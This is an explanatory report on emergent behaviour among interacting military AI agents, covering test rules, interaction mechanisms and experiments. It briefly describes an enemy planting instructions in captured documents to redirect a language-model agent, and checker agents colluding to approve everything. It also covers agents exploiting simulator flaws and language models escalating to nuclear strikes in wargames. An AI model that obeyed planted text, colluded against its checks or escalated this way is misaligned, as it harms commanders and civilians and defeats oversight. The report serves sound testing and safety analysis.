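# Emergent behaviour among military AI agents: free-play testing and monitoring after fielding

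## What emergent behaviour is and how the military tests for it

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that arises when several parts interact and that none of them shows alone. For example, a traffic jam can form on a road without an accident, even though no driver intends it and one car could not create it alone. Armed forces are buying more and more AI agents, which are systems that choose their own actions in response to what they perceive. These agents will share a battlespace with one another, with conventional weapons and with soldiers, so testing each agent by itself gives only weak evidence about what they will do together.

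*Lessons in Learning* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, opens with a fictional case that illustrates the problem. In 2035, during a war in eastern Europe, a surveillance drone flying at 5,000 metres detects what looks like a tank among trees. A nearby commander sends two loitering munitions, weapons that can wait in the air over an area before they dive on a target. The two come from different manufacturers because nothing else was available. As they approach, one classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence. Jamming cuts both off from any operator, their batteries are running low, and the vehicle is about to move.

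Several rules could determine what the munitions do. They could defer to the surveillance drone, which probably has the better sensors. They could hold fire at any sign of a friendly vehicle. Or each could follow its own logic, in which case one attacks and the other turns away. Each rule has merits, but nobody has chosen one for this pair. CNAS points out that a working radio link between the two munitions would not be enough either, because they could exchange their classifications and still fail to agree on a course of action.

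### Must emergent behaviour be a surprise?

The main US rulebook for operational testing of AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), defines emergent behaviour as "unexpected patterns, actions, or behaviors that arise from the interactions of simple components" inside a complex AI system, without anyone having explicitly programmed them. (The Trump administration has since rebranded the department as the Department of War; the manual keeps its old name.)

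In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) define emergence as the interaction of parts producing effects that the parts do not have on their own. They wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit corporation that runs federally funded research centres on security questions. Their definition does not require surprise. Emergent effects can be expected or unexpected, and either kind can be desirable or undesirable. Testers have a different job in each of the four combinations. The table lists the jobs that Porter and colleagues assign, along with examples added as illustrations.

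| | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | Drones divide a search area among themselves, as their designers intended. Testers confirm that this works. | Two types of drone are known to get in each other's way, so operating procedures keep them apart. Testers check that the procedures work. |
| **Unexpected** | A group hits on a useful tactic that nobody taught it. Testers should not spend scarce resources hunting for such cases. | One system's actions create situations that another never met in training, and the second reacts badly. Testers try to make this unlikely. |

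IDA's definition is better for planning tests. Under the manual's definition, emergent behaviour must be unexpected, but what is unexpected depends on the observer, so a harmful interaction would no longer count as emergent once an engineer predicted it. The manual's definition also excludes the behaviour armed forces pay for when they buy systems that cooperate. And it places the interacting components inside one AI system, so it fits several AI models aboard a single drone better than two munitions from rival firms.

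Surprise alone does not make a behaviour emergent, either. Porter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that cannot tell valid driving surfaces from invalid ones and takes a "shortcut" through a cornfield. This may surprise the owner, but the car's own design fully explains it. Its developers or testers failed to consider part of the space in which it would operate. Testing one car on better-chosen terrain would have exposed the fault, whereas an emergent fault will not appear until testers bring the right parts together.

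Part of the munitions case is an ordinary fault by this standard. A munition that mistakes a friendly carrier for a tank has a recognition fault that it would also show alone, so a tester could find it with one munition, one carrier and some trees. The standoff, or the half-executed attack, requires two munitions. Real incidents will often mix the two kinds of fault, and Porter and colleagues recommend judging emergence by the size of its effect instead of deciding whether it exists.

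### The systems at issue

Drone swarms are the most familiar example of emergent behaviour. The drones in a swarm coordinate with one another while a few people supervise the whole group, and this coordination is an expected and desirable emergent behaviour. The stakes rise with the number of systems. CNAS notes that warfighting concepts now involve hundreds or thousands of autonomous systems, and that without communications links their operators may not know that a friendly-fire risk exists.

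In crewed and uncrewed teams, a piloted aircraft or manned vehicle works alongside machines that make some of their own decisions, so a person is one of the interacting agents. The pilot and the uncrewed aircraft respond to each other, and a test that leaves out either one cannot show that interaction.

Agents for command staffs carry no weapons, but they influence people who do. The clearest US example is Agent Network, which the Pentagon unveiled on 25 June 2026. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, it is the second of seven "pace-setting projects" in the department's AI strategy and will begin with military decision-making and predictive targeting. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project, with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe as partners, according to the official release, Department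 of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders targeting options "within seconds". Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported the department's statement that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously.

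That assurance covers the last step but leaves open how the agents will affect one another before a commander sees anything. Cameron Stanley, who heads the responsible office, told reporters that established defence companies and newcomers would supply an "interoperable network of AI agents", so products from several makers will have to work together, much like the munitions in the CNAS case. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that individually valid outputs may conflict when a staff combines them. They add that some behaviour appears only when agents and operators are brought together, and is hard to trace to any single component. A human supervisor at the end of the chain would then be choosing among options without knowing which interaction had shaped them.

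### Kinds of trial

Military testers traditionally work in two stages. In developmental testing, they look for faults and check the system against its specification while engineers are still building it. In operational testing, they have typical military users operate the system in realistic combat conditions to find out whether a unit can carry out its mission with it.

The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), lists emergent behaviour and human-machine teaming among the things to test during development. It advises against waiting for the second stage, where the surroundings are more realistic, because a late discovery means costly rework. The Pentagon's chief operational tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), goes further. The office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes to "greatly reduce, if not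 eliminate" the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing. This is attractive for studying emergent behaviour because data from every stage would go into one pool. However, the independent testing at the end could become less thorough, and the report's introduction does not explain how the office would prevent that.

Trials also differ in how much the planners decide beforehand. In a scripted trial, the planners fix the order of events and the participants' actions, so they can repeat a run (one complete play of the scenario), change a single condition and compare the results. In free play, the participants and the red force (the people and systems that play the enemy) make their own decisions within their mission and safety rules.

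Scripted trials are good at confirming interactions that somebody has already thought of, but they are less suited to finding unexpected ones, because the scriptwriter has to imagine an interaction before the trial can include it. Porter and colleagues therefore propose a regular joint free-play exercise, in which autonomous systems from all the services take part and nobody plans test points in advance. The systems would record their own data, and analysts would afterwards check whether their simulations reproduce what happened. The researchers acknowledge that so many things vary at once in an uncontrolled exercise that finding the exact cause of a given behaviour is nearly impossible, and they expect to need controlled tests to diagnose whatever the exercise turns up.

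Neither has to happen entirely on a range. Live, virtual and constructive simulation combines real people using real equipment (live), real people operating simulators (virtual) and forces that exist only in software (constructive). Two real drones could fly over a test range while a pilot in a simulator plays the crewed aircraft and a computer supplies forty more drones and the enemy's air defences. The Department of Defense expects testers to combine the three so that they can explore failures safely, and DOT&E considers live testing across all combat scenarios infeasible. But a simulated drone does only what its model allows. If an interaction depends on a detail the modeller left out, such as a sensor that misreads another drone's exhaust, no number of simulated runs will reveal it. US rules therefore require evidence that a simulation is faithful enough for its purpose before testers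 rely on its results.

### Who tests, who buys and who approves

In the US system, a programme manager runs the purchase and organises much of the developmental testing with the contractor. Each service has an operational test agency, separate from its buyers, that conducts the operational test. DOT&E oversees the programmes on an oversight list and reports to the Secretary and to Congress. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the developmental test strategy for the largest programmes under developmental-test oversight. A milestone decision authority, an official whose seniority depends on the programme, decides whether the programme can proceed.

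Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, evaluation and the determination to field a system. Testing generates data about how the system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. Someone outside the test organisation usually makes the determination, weighing that judgement together with operational need, cost and schedule. An authority can therefore read an accurate report of a harmful interaction and still field the system because the need is urgent.

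This structure is organised around individual programmes, which is awkward when a problem arises from the interaction between two programmes' systems. Porter and colleagues predict that if an Air Force system triggers undesirable behaviour in an Army system, each service will want the other to fix it. The usual practice is to require a new system to work with a specified list of older ones. Porter and colleagues doubt that this can last once systems learn their own behaviour, and they would give a central joint organisation most of the responsibility for testing for emergent behaviour.

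Military procurement is meanwhile changing quickly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, *Under new management*, July 2026). He also set up Project Agincourt to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. Its leaders wrote in an October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the department expands and which it cuts. The project should produce an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, but the letter gives no date for the start of operational testing (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). By December, the project's leadership had issued a memo setting near-term deadlines for the new command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to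 firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Competitions and exercises could supply a good deal of free play, but their usual purpose is to find out which product performs best, so someone would need the separate job of recording how the products affect one another.

### What the rules require

DoD Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024. Three of its provisions bear directly on emergent behaviour:

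- Operational and live-fire testing of an AI model as part of a larger system must include "characterization of emergent behavior" as the system learns and changes in response to its input data (live-fire testing examines survivability and lethality).
- The integrated test team, which brings the parties to a programme's testing together, must document unexpected or emergent behaviour of the systems under test.
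- The test organisations must document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment.

The second duty is the most useful because its phrase "unexpected or emergent" covers even behaviour that somebody predicted, which the manual's glossary would exclude. The first applies to a system that learns from the data it encounters, so it leaves out clashes between munitions with frozen software. The Department of Defense also tells planners to consider each AI model in a system and the models' combined outcomes, and to evaluate how well users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. These provisions are worthwhile, but they leave planners to decide how many runs are enough, how serious an interaction must be before it counts against a system, and which other programmes' equipment should be present. Further provisions deal with systems after fielding.

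The larger limitation is one of scope. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and it expressly does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI "and other advanced types of AI". Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it over many attempts, and researchers often use it to teach drones to manoeuvre and cooperate. Generative AI includes the language models on which most current software agents run. A target classifier in a loitering munition would thus normally fall under the manual, while a swarm controller trained by reward would not, and neither would Agent Network if it runs on language models. The general rules on operational testing still apply to such systems; the procedures written specifically for AI do not. The drafters' reason was that test procedures for these techniques had not matured, and they promised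 an update when they do. (The text is not quite consistent here: it gives hallucinations, a typical fault of generative AI, as one thing that test plans must account for.)

That update had not appeared by July 2026, when the Department of War's official list of issuances, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the manual with its original date and no changes. A revision seems likely, since DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals.

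British rules start from governance. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which directs defence organisations to manage the ethical and safety risks of AI over a system's whole life and to assign senior responsibility for them. It is broader than the American manual and much less of a test procedure. Later ministry guidance, which Richard and colleagues cite, describes test and evaluation as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence about how systems behave and perform. Its purposes are to understand systems, improve them, and assure that they are safe and fit for use. Free play serves the first purpose, since testers learn something from a run that ends in behaviour nobody can yet explain, even if it gives them no basis for a pass or a fail.

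## How interacting agents and people produce behaviour no one designed

In a crowded battlespace, much of what an agent perceives results from other agents' actions, so agents can change one another's behaviour. Porter and colleagues point out that the systems need no communication link or awareness of each other for this to happen. The resulting mechanisms differ in how they start and how a tester would notice them, though a single incident can involve several.

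### One agent creates situations another never met in training

Machine learning systems are trained on examples that predate whatever equipment the armed forces buy next. Suppose an army trains a robotic supply convoy to scatter when a plume of dust rises ahead, because in the training data such a plume usually came from a shell. The army later buys a delivery drone that hovers low over the road to drop off batteries, and its rotors raise dust. The convoy scatters into a field that nobody has checked for mines, even though the drone worked as its makers promised and the convoy's software has not changed since it passed its tests.

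In this example the older system misbehaves. Porter and colleagues expect such cases, in which a new system behaves well but prompts odd behaviour in systems already in service. A trial that monitors only the new system will miss this. A tester who knows about the dust can reproduce the fault with one vehicle and a large fan, but nobody had a reason to try the fan before the drone arrived.

The damage depends on how the second system handles unfamiliar inputs. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest asking whether a system's performance declines gradually or collapses near the edge of the conditions it was built for. Some reinforcement-learning systems work like lookup tables and have no response to an input absent from training. A convoy that slowed down and called its operator would have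 been a much smaller problem than one that drove into a minefield.

### Agents react to each other in a loop

Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, give an everyday example from satellite telephone calls. Because of the delay on the line, both people start talking at once, both stop, and both start again. Ordinary speaking habits and a delay are enough to produce this pattern.

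Agents can do the same with movements. In a hypothetical example, two drones from different makers fly side by side, and each answers the other's last move with a move 0.8 times as large. A gust pushes drone A by 10 metres. Drone B shifts 8 metres in response, and A then shifts 6.4 metres. Each full exchange multiplies the disturbance by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so it soon dies away.

Then the maker of drone A issues an update that raises its response to 1.3, perhaps to help it hold formation in strong wind. The product is now 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. In general, if the two responses are *a* and *b*, a disturbance of size *d* becomes *d* × (*ab*)ⁿ after *n* exchanges, so it shrinks when *ab* is below 1 and grows when *ab* is above 1.

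| Exchanges | Disturbance before the update (product 0.64) | Disturbance after the update (product 1.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m | 10 m |
| 5 | 1.1 m | 12.2 m |
| 10 | 0.1 m | 14.8 m |
| 20 | about 1 mm | 21.9 m |
| 50 | effectively zero | 71 m |

If an exchange takes half a second, the disturbance doubles in about nine seconds.

Both drones would still pass a solo test, in which each flies beside a scripted aircraft that moves 10 metres and then holds its position. Drone A moves 13 metres and settles, while drone B moves 8 metres and settles. If the specification allows 15 metres, both pass. The disturbance ends after one response because the scripted aircraft does not react to the drone. The testers have correctly measured the drones' responses as 1.3 and 0.8 times the other aircraft's movement, but the outcome when the drones fly together depends on the product of these two numbers,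 which the testers cannot measure with one drone.

Whether the updated drone is stable therefore depends on its partner. If the partner responds at 0.7, the product of their responses is 0.91 and the disturbance fades. A buyer could make every pair stable by requiring every maker to keep its drone's response below 1, but larger groups could still be unstable. If each of three drones responds to both of the others at 0.8 and adds the two responses together, total movement grows by a factor of 1.6 at every step, from 10 metres to 16 and then to 25.6. This is one reason to accept the prediction by Porter and colleagues that testing systems in pairs will not be enough.

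Real drones have a top speed, so the growth eventually stops and they may weave from side to side indefinitely. Many agents also switch between actions instead of responding in proportion. Larwood and colleagues give the example of an indicator that shows green above 50% and red below it, so that a tiny fluctuation around 50% reverses the output. Several such systems in sequence may amplify the instability. A designer can damp it with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off, such as 55% for green and 45% for red. This slows the system's reaction, which the designer of an air-defence system may not want to accept.

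### Errors and actions cascade

In a cascade, a problem spreads through systems that rely on one another. Richard and colleagues observe that an error can seem more credible each time an agent relays it. Suppose a surveillance drone labels a civilian lorry as a possible missile launcher. Software that merges reports into a common map records it simply as a launcher. A planning agent then sends another drone to look. That drone receives the label along with the location, so its software accepts a weaker match than usual. The commander now sees three systems agree, although all three rely on the first drone's doubtful image.

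Whether an error grows or fades seems to depend more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. If the last drone had examined the lorry without receiving the label, the chain would have included an independent check.

One agent's action can also set off a chain of others. For example, a radar shuts down to avoid an incoming missile, a neighbouring battery that relied on its coverage switches to self-protection and stops sharing tracks, and a group of drones that needed those tracks flies home. Each response is sensible on its own. Similar chains can occur inside one machine, where a new software module that connects directly to only one other module may still affect everything downstream.

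The connection that matters most is hard to guess. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a broad survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the power lines most likely to bring down a grid are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded. Connections can also change during use. If planning agents prefer whichever source answers fastest, they may all come to rely on one automated feed, although nobody chose it as the main source.

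Systems can even fail together without exchanging anything. Few companies can afford to build the most capable AI models, so many agents may run on a small number of similar models and share their weaknesses. Suppose two target classifiers each misread one vehicle in 20. If their errors are independent, both misread the same vehicle one time in 400. If both inherit their errors from the same underlying model, this could happen as often as one time in 20. A rule that requires two systems to agree before firing could then fail up to twenty times as often as it would if their errors were independent.

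### Agents that learn together settle on private habits

When agents learn as a team, several ways of cooperating may earn the same reward, and training settles on one. Hammond and colleagues compare this to driving on the left or the right, since either rule keeps drivers safe but the two are incompatible. They reproduced this conflict with language models trained on different countries' driving rules.

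Cooperation is harder to certify than competition. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, a designer can aim for a strategy that guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does. Cooperation has no comparable guarantee, because the value of an agent's habit depends on whether its partner has a matching one. A drone team's excellent score with familiar teammates is therefore weak evidence of how well its members will work with strangers.

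Four drones that trained together might learn that a brief climb means "I am taking the nearest target". Nobody specified this signal, and the developers may not know that it exists. It works well until the enemy shoots down one drone and its replacement comes from a different training run. The replacement climbs to clear a hill, the others read this as the signal, and none of them attacks the nearest target. A pilot flying with the group might mistake the signal for a fault, and an enemy who has watched enough flights might learn to imitate it.

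Such habits can form without anyone intending them. Porter and colleagues cite game-playing agents from the AI company OpenAI that learned to coordinate without being explicitly trained to. They needed only extensive training and a picture of the game that included the other agents' actions. When several agents learn at once, it can also be unclear whose action produced a good result, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. A pointless habit that happened to accompany success may therefore survive training. Reinforcement learning is the technique most likely to produce these habits, but the main US test manual for AI excludes it, leaving testers with the least procedural guidance on it.

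### Sound outputs conflict when combined

Richard and colleagues describe a planning agent that hands supply, strike and intelligence collection to separate subagents. Each returns a competent plan, but the plans assume different positions and timings for the same forces. As a hypothetical example, the strike plan has a brigade crossing a river at 04:00, but the supply plan delivers the brigade's fuel to the near bank at 06:00, and the collection plan moves the surveillance drones elsewhere at 03:00. An evaluator who marked each plan separately could pass all three despite these conflicts.

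The same can happen with physical manoeuvres. Two aircraft on a collision course may both climb to avoid each other and still collide, though either climb would have worked if the other aircraft had held its course. Unlike the loop between the drones, this can cause harm after a single manoeuvre by each aircraft.

Better communication helps, but only partly. Hammond and colleagues note that agents with identical goals can coordinate if one announces its action and the rest follow. However, the agents must recognise what needs coordinating, and the supply agent has no reason to announce a crossing time it treats as settled. They must also interpret messages the same way, since "secure the bridge" could mean guarding it or clearing it of explosives.

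In a traditional headquarters, the officers planning fuel and fires would probably have found the mismatch by talking to each other. Richard and colleagues warn that when an agent takes over their coordination, the checking that happened in those conversations disappears.

### Operators change the behaviour of the whole

Larwood and colleagues treat a person and a machine as two linked decision loops. Each observes, interprets what it observes, decides and acts, possibly at a very different speed from the other. In their invented example, a machine assistant recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller, who cannot understand them quickly enough. The controller may stop looking at the recommendations or accept them without understanding them. The same machine fault can lead to opposite human behaviour, and testers cannot tell which will occur by testing the machine alone.

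Operators who trust a system too much use it in conditions where it performs badly. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes that critics of military decision-support tools often raise automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine's output, and action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing. A tool that continually proposes targets could encourage both. Soldiers who trust equipment too little abandon it. Porter and colleagues report that troops leave behind, turn off or ignore many pieces of fielded equipment despite official plans for using them. Their sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know how widespread this is.

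People also change their tactics around a machine. A pilot who distrusts an uncrewed wingman may fly wider to leave it room. The wingman's software closes the gap, and the pilot, now more suspicious, moves away again, creating a reaction loop. Porter and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which trust affects the person's decisions and those decisions affect what the machine does. This makes it difficult to judge either partner separately. If the machine doesn't do a task, it may have chosen badly, or it may have left the task to a human partner who normally does it.

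Very low and very high workloads both cause problems for supervisors. They become bored and complacent when very little happens, and when too much happens they drop tasks, possibly including monitoring. The machine keeps running, so overall performance may hold up even though nobody is exercising meaningful control. Suppose an officer needs 20 seconds to check a recommendation, and so can check three a minute. On a quiet morning the system produces one a minute. During an attack it produces twelve a minute, so the officer must approve or ignore at least nine of them without checking.

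Richard and colleagues make the same point about agents that reassign units continuously. The system's rate of output sets the supervisor's workload, and the time to intervene is shortest when operations are fastest. They add that approval rates rise both when recommendations improve and when approval becomes routine, so a 99% approval rate could reflect either. Research they cite also finds that more automation improves routine performance but worsens people's recovery when the automation fails. Porter and colleagues therefore advise "extreme skepticism" when a programme offers human oversight as a late remedy for a system's deficiencies, meaning that the programme should have to show that its supervisors can intervene in practice.

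### What people have been smoothing over

Porter and colleagues argue that people also prevent a great deal of trouble. American forces fight jointly but mostly test their systems separately. Testers check that each system performs its own function, while the services train people to combine the systems in battle. This works because people compensate when machines fit together poorly. They re-enter coordinates in a different format, fly around an unexpected helicopter, or telephone to query an order that makes no sense. IDA's researchers call people the "lubricant" between systems. As people move from operating machines to supervising them, or leave the process altogether, the forces lose this flexibility, and early AI is too rigid to replace it.

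The number of autonomous systems also matters. While there are few, the human-controlled majority can adapt to them. As their number grows, they will increasingly encounter each other with no human operator on either side. In a hypothetical force of 100 systems, if 10 are autonomous, 45 of the 4,950 possible pairs consist of two autonomous systems, which is less than 1%. If 50 are autonomous, the number of such pairs is 1,225, or about 25%. A fivefold increase in autonomous systems therefore produces about 27 times as many such pairs.

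The argument is a prediction from 2020 with no measurements behind it. Its assumption about rigidity is also outdated, since language models can now cope with an unfamiliar format or a badly worded order. They could take over some of the smoothing, although the same researchers warned that flexible systems may interact in even stranger ways. People can also cause undesired emergent behaviour themselves. Tate and Sparrow cite gridlock, which human drivers produce on their own. They still judge autonomous systems, with or without people, to be more prone to such behaviour than purely human systems, but they give no data for this.

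I think the argument is strongest as a warning about test evidence. Results from trials with attentive people at the controls do not carry over to a version of the system without them. Before an armed force removes a post, it should record what problems the person in it fixes on an ordinary day.

### Why the agents' goals matter

The mechanisms describe how trouble arises. Hammond and colleagues add a classification by the agents' goals, which is useful because the remedies differ:

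- Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to align their actions. The two loitering munitions in the CNAS case are an example.
- Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that they could have improved on, in the sense that another outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. This does not require an enemy. Two allied batteries might draw on the same stock of interceptors, each set to protect its own base, and exhaust the stock by firing too early.
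- Collusion is cooperation where the designers did not want any. An agent that proposes targets and an agent that checks them, both scored on speed, might settle into approving everything.

A common signalling rule could fix miscoordination. It would help less with the two batteries, whose agents may have an incentive to exaggerate their needs, and a better link between the target agents could make collusion easier. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems become better at communicating, except where decisions take a split second or communication is impractical. These exceptions cover jamming and close combat, so armed forces should not count on this improvement.

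The survey also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Among them, network effects cover the cascades and shared weaknesses described earlier, and destabilising dynamics cover feedback loops. Selection pressures in training and competition can favour undesirable behaviour, and information asymmetries arise when agents hold different private information. Problems of commitment and trust arise when agents cannot make credible promises or hold rigidly to mistaken ones.

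The remaining two, emergent agency and multi-agent security, deserve particular attention from military testers. Emergent agency means that a combination of harmless systems acquires a capability or goal that none of them has alone. One agent might locate telephones, another map buildings and another schedule drone flights. Together they could follow a named person, even if no authority had approved that use. Multi-agent security covers attacks that exploit the connections between agents, such as planting false content in one agent that spreads to others.

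Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the factors overlap and that the list may be incomplete. For military purposes, the larger gap is that the survey covers operators much less than AI agents, so planners should use it alongside the research on trust and workload.

### What language-model agents add

Many newer agents combine a language model with software that gives it memory, tools and the ability to delegate. Richard and colleagues explain how each of these additions makes an agent's behaviour in testing a less reliable guide to its behaviour in service.

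An agent with memory changes as it works, even if its software version stays the same. In one scenario, a system maintains a picture of activity at sea and passes it from one watch to the next. It includes its own inferences alongside real observations without marking which is which, so a guess made on one watch can be treated as fact on the next. Agents that share a memory may all shift together, in which case comparing them with one another would not reveal the shift.

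An agent with tools chooses which databases and sensors to consult, and so determines part of its own input. It may also treat text it retrieves as an instruction, so an enemy could redirect its work by planting a sentence in a document that is later captured. The set of tools can also grow after approval, which creates connections that no tester examined.

Engineers normally define the interface between components in a specification that testers can check against. When language-model agents delegate tasks to each other, the interface is often a prose summary that one agent writes afresh and another interprets, so small changes of meaning accumulate. Suppose each step independently preserves the commander's intent 95% of the time and no later step repairs a loss. A chain of ten steps then preserves it about 60% of the time, and a chain of twenty about 36%. Real steps are not independent,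 and agents sometimes catch errors, so these figures only illustrate why long chains deserve suspicion.

Language-model agents may also reorder their priorities, for example because they received new intelligence or misread an order. These changes look the same from outside, and agents at lower levels of command will adjust their tasks in either case.

The paper infers most of these problems from how agents work and includes no original tests. In its review, seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. A tester who replaces one agent and gets a different plan should therefore run both versions many times before attributing the change to an interaction.

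### Signs of each mechanism

Finding a cause is difficult even with one system. Tate and Sparrow describe a target-warning system that sometimes misses a threat. The sensor may not have detected it, or the software may have misidentified it, rated it unimportant or wrongly withheld the warning. Each additional agent adds more possible causes. Testers can still narrow the search by looking for outward signs. The signs in the table are inferred from the mechanisms and are not a validated checklist. Each also has a more ordinary explanation that testers should rule out.

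| Mechanism | Observable sign | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| One agent creates unfamiliar situations for another | An older system behaves oddly only when a newer one is nearby | A coincidental change in weather or terrain |
| Reaction loop | Moves alternate between agents and persist or grow after the original disturbance has ended | Both agents are responding to a continuing outside cause, such as gusts |
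| Cascading error | Several systems hold the same wrong detail, and their records lead back to one source | Several sensors made the same mistake independently |
| Cascading action | Systems change mode or withdraw one after another, in the order in which they depend on each other | A common order or a widespread loss of communications |
| Shared weakness | Systems that exchanged nothing fail in the same way on the same input | The target was truly ambiguous, or the enemy disguised it well |
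| Private habits from joint training | Performance falls when an equally capable outsider replaces a team member; an unexplained movement or transmission regularly precedes joint action | The replacement is faulty |
| Conflicting outputs | Each output passes its own check, but the combined plan contains incompatible times, places or resources | One agent received outdated data |
| Over-trust | Operators approve almost everything quickly, including deliberate errors that testers have inserted | The inserted errors were too subtle for any operator to detect |
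| Under-trust | Operators switch the system off, ignore it or repeat its work by hand | The system was irrelevant to that mission |
| Overload and lost time | Unchecked recommendations pile up, or checks become shorter, as the tempo rises | A poor display or slow communications link |
| Accumulated memory in a language-model agent | The agent's answers to the same request change after a period of use, with no software update | Ordinary variation between runs |

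## What experiments and incidents have shown

To show that a behaviour is emergent, a tester must compare what the agents do as a group with what the same agents do alone, or with other partners, under otherwise similar conditions. Few published studies include this comparison, and it is never available for accidents. Several well-known cases turn out to be ordinary faults or, without the comparison, cannot be classified.

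### Learned behaviour in simulated games

The best-known experiment is OpenAI's hide-and-seek study, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). It placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40% of each game. At every step after that, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite score. Agents earned no points for touching objects.

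After about 25 million games, the hiders were dragging boxes together and locking them in place as a shelter. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump in. Ten million games later, the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the arena before building anything. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after about 380 million games in all, the seekers moved a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they started building.

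Ramp-locking is emergent, because a hider has no reason to lock a ramp until seekers have learned to use one. Box-riding is harder to classify. It worked because the simulator let an agent propel itself without standing on the ground and carry along any box it was gripping. This was an ordinary fault, since one seeker, one box and one ramp would be enough to reproduce it, but the agents found it because they were competing. When the researchers instead rewarded agents for reaching unfamiliar situations, the agents moved boxes much less once they had to keep track of the whole scene.

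This is a warning to military modellers that a clever tactic in simulation may depend on a flaw in the simulator. The study cannot show how common such discoveries are, since its main result comes from three training runs of one game. Fewer stages appeared when the researchers varied the arena less.

*Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition* (Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2022), a study from the US Army Research Laboratory, examined how a trained agent behaves against opponents it never trained with, which is closer to the problem of fielding. The researchers trained three pursuers and one slightly more capable evader together in an empty two-dimensional arena. They then stopped the evader from learning and replaced its opponents with scripted ones. "Chasers" headed for the evader's current position, while "interceptors" headed for the nearest point where they could cut it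 off. Each team played 1,000 test games.

| Pursuing team | Collisions with the evader |
|---|---|
| Three trained pursuers | 99,700 |
| Three interceptors | 1,377 |
| Two interceptors, one chaser | 1,109 |
| One interceptor, two chasers | 907 |
| Three chasers | 144 |

The evader also moved differently against unfamiliar opponents. In tests against the pursuers it had trained with, its average distance from the centre was between 0.75 and 0.85 units, in an arena that extended one unit in each direction. Against all the scripted teams it kept to tighter circles, with averages between 0.5 and 0.55. Its software had not changed, so the new opponents must have brought out the behaviour. This is emergence, and it matches the mechanism in which one agent creates situations that another never met in training.

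A tester who saw only the first team's results would have badly underestimated the evader. However, the scripted pursuers took no account of one another, so part of the fall in collisions reflects weaker opposition. The study also used only one trained evader, and Sharma and colleagues say they need more data to confirm the finding.

Their method of detecting the change may be useful to testers. They divided the arena into 25 squares and measured how long the evader spent in each. Ten standard classification techniques told the opposing teams apart with at least 96% accuracy using only these times. The U.S. Army (2022) presented this as a way to evaluate agents whose inner workings testers cannot inspect, but acknowledged that the setting was highly simplified.

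### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments with language models have attracted more attention because their results include nuclear war. The forerunner of the current studies was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each agent chose among 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three opening scenarios, running each combination ten times, and scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

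The average score was higher at the end than at the start for every combination of model and scenario, although most increases were not statistically significant. In some runs, the score rose by more than 50% in a single turn. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. About 0.2% of its actions in that scenario were nuclear, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear action in any scenario. The nations built up their forces over time with all the models.

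This resembles an arms race, which would be emergent behaviour, but the study's design makes it impossible to confirm this. The researchers did not run a nation against passive neighbours or mix different models in one game. Even in the neutral scenario, they gave some nations conflicting goals. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time, which suggests that much of the behaviour came from the individual model. Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

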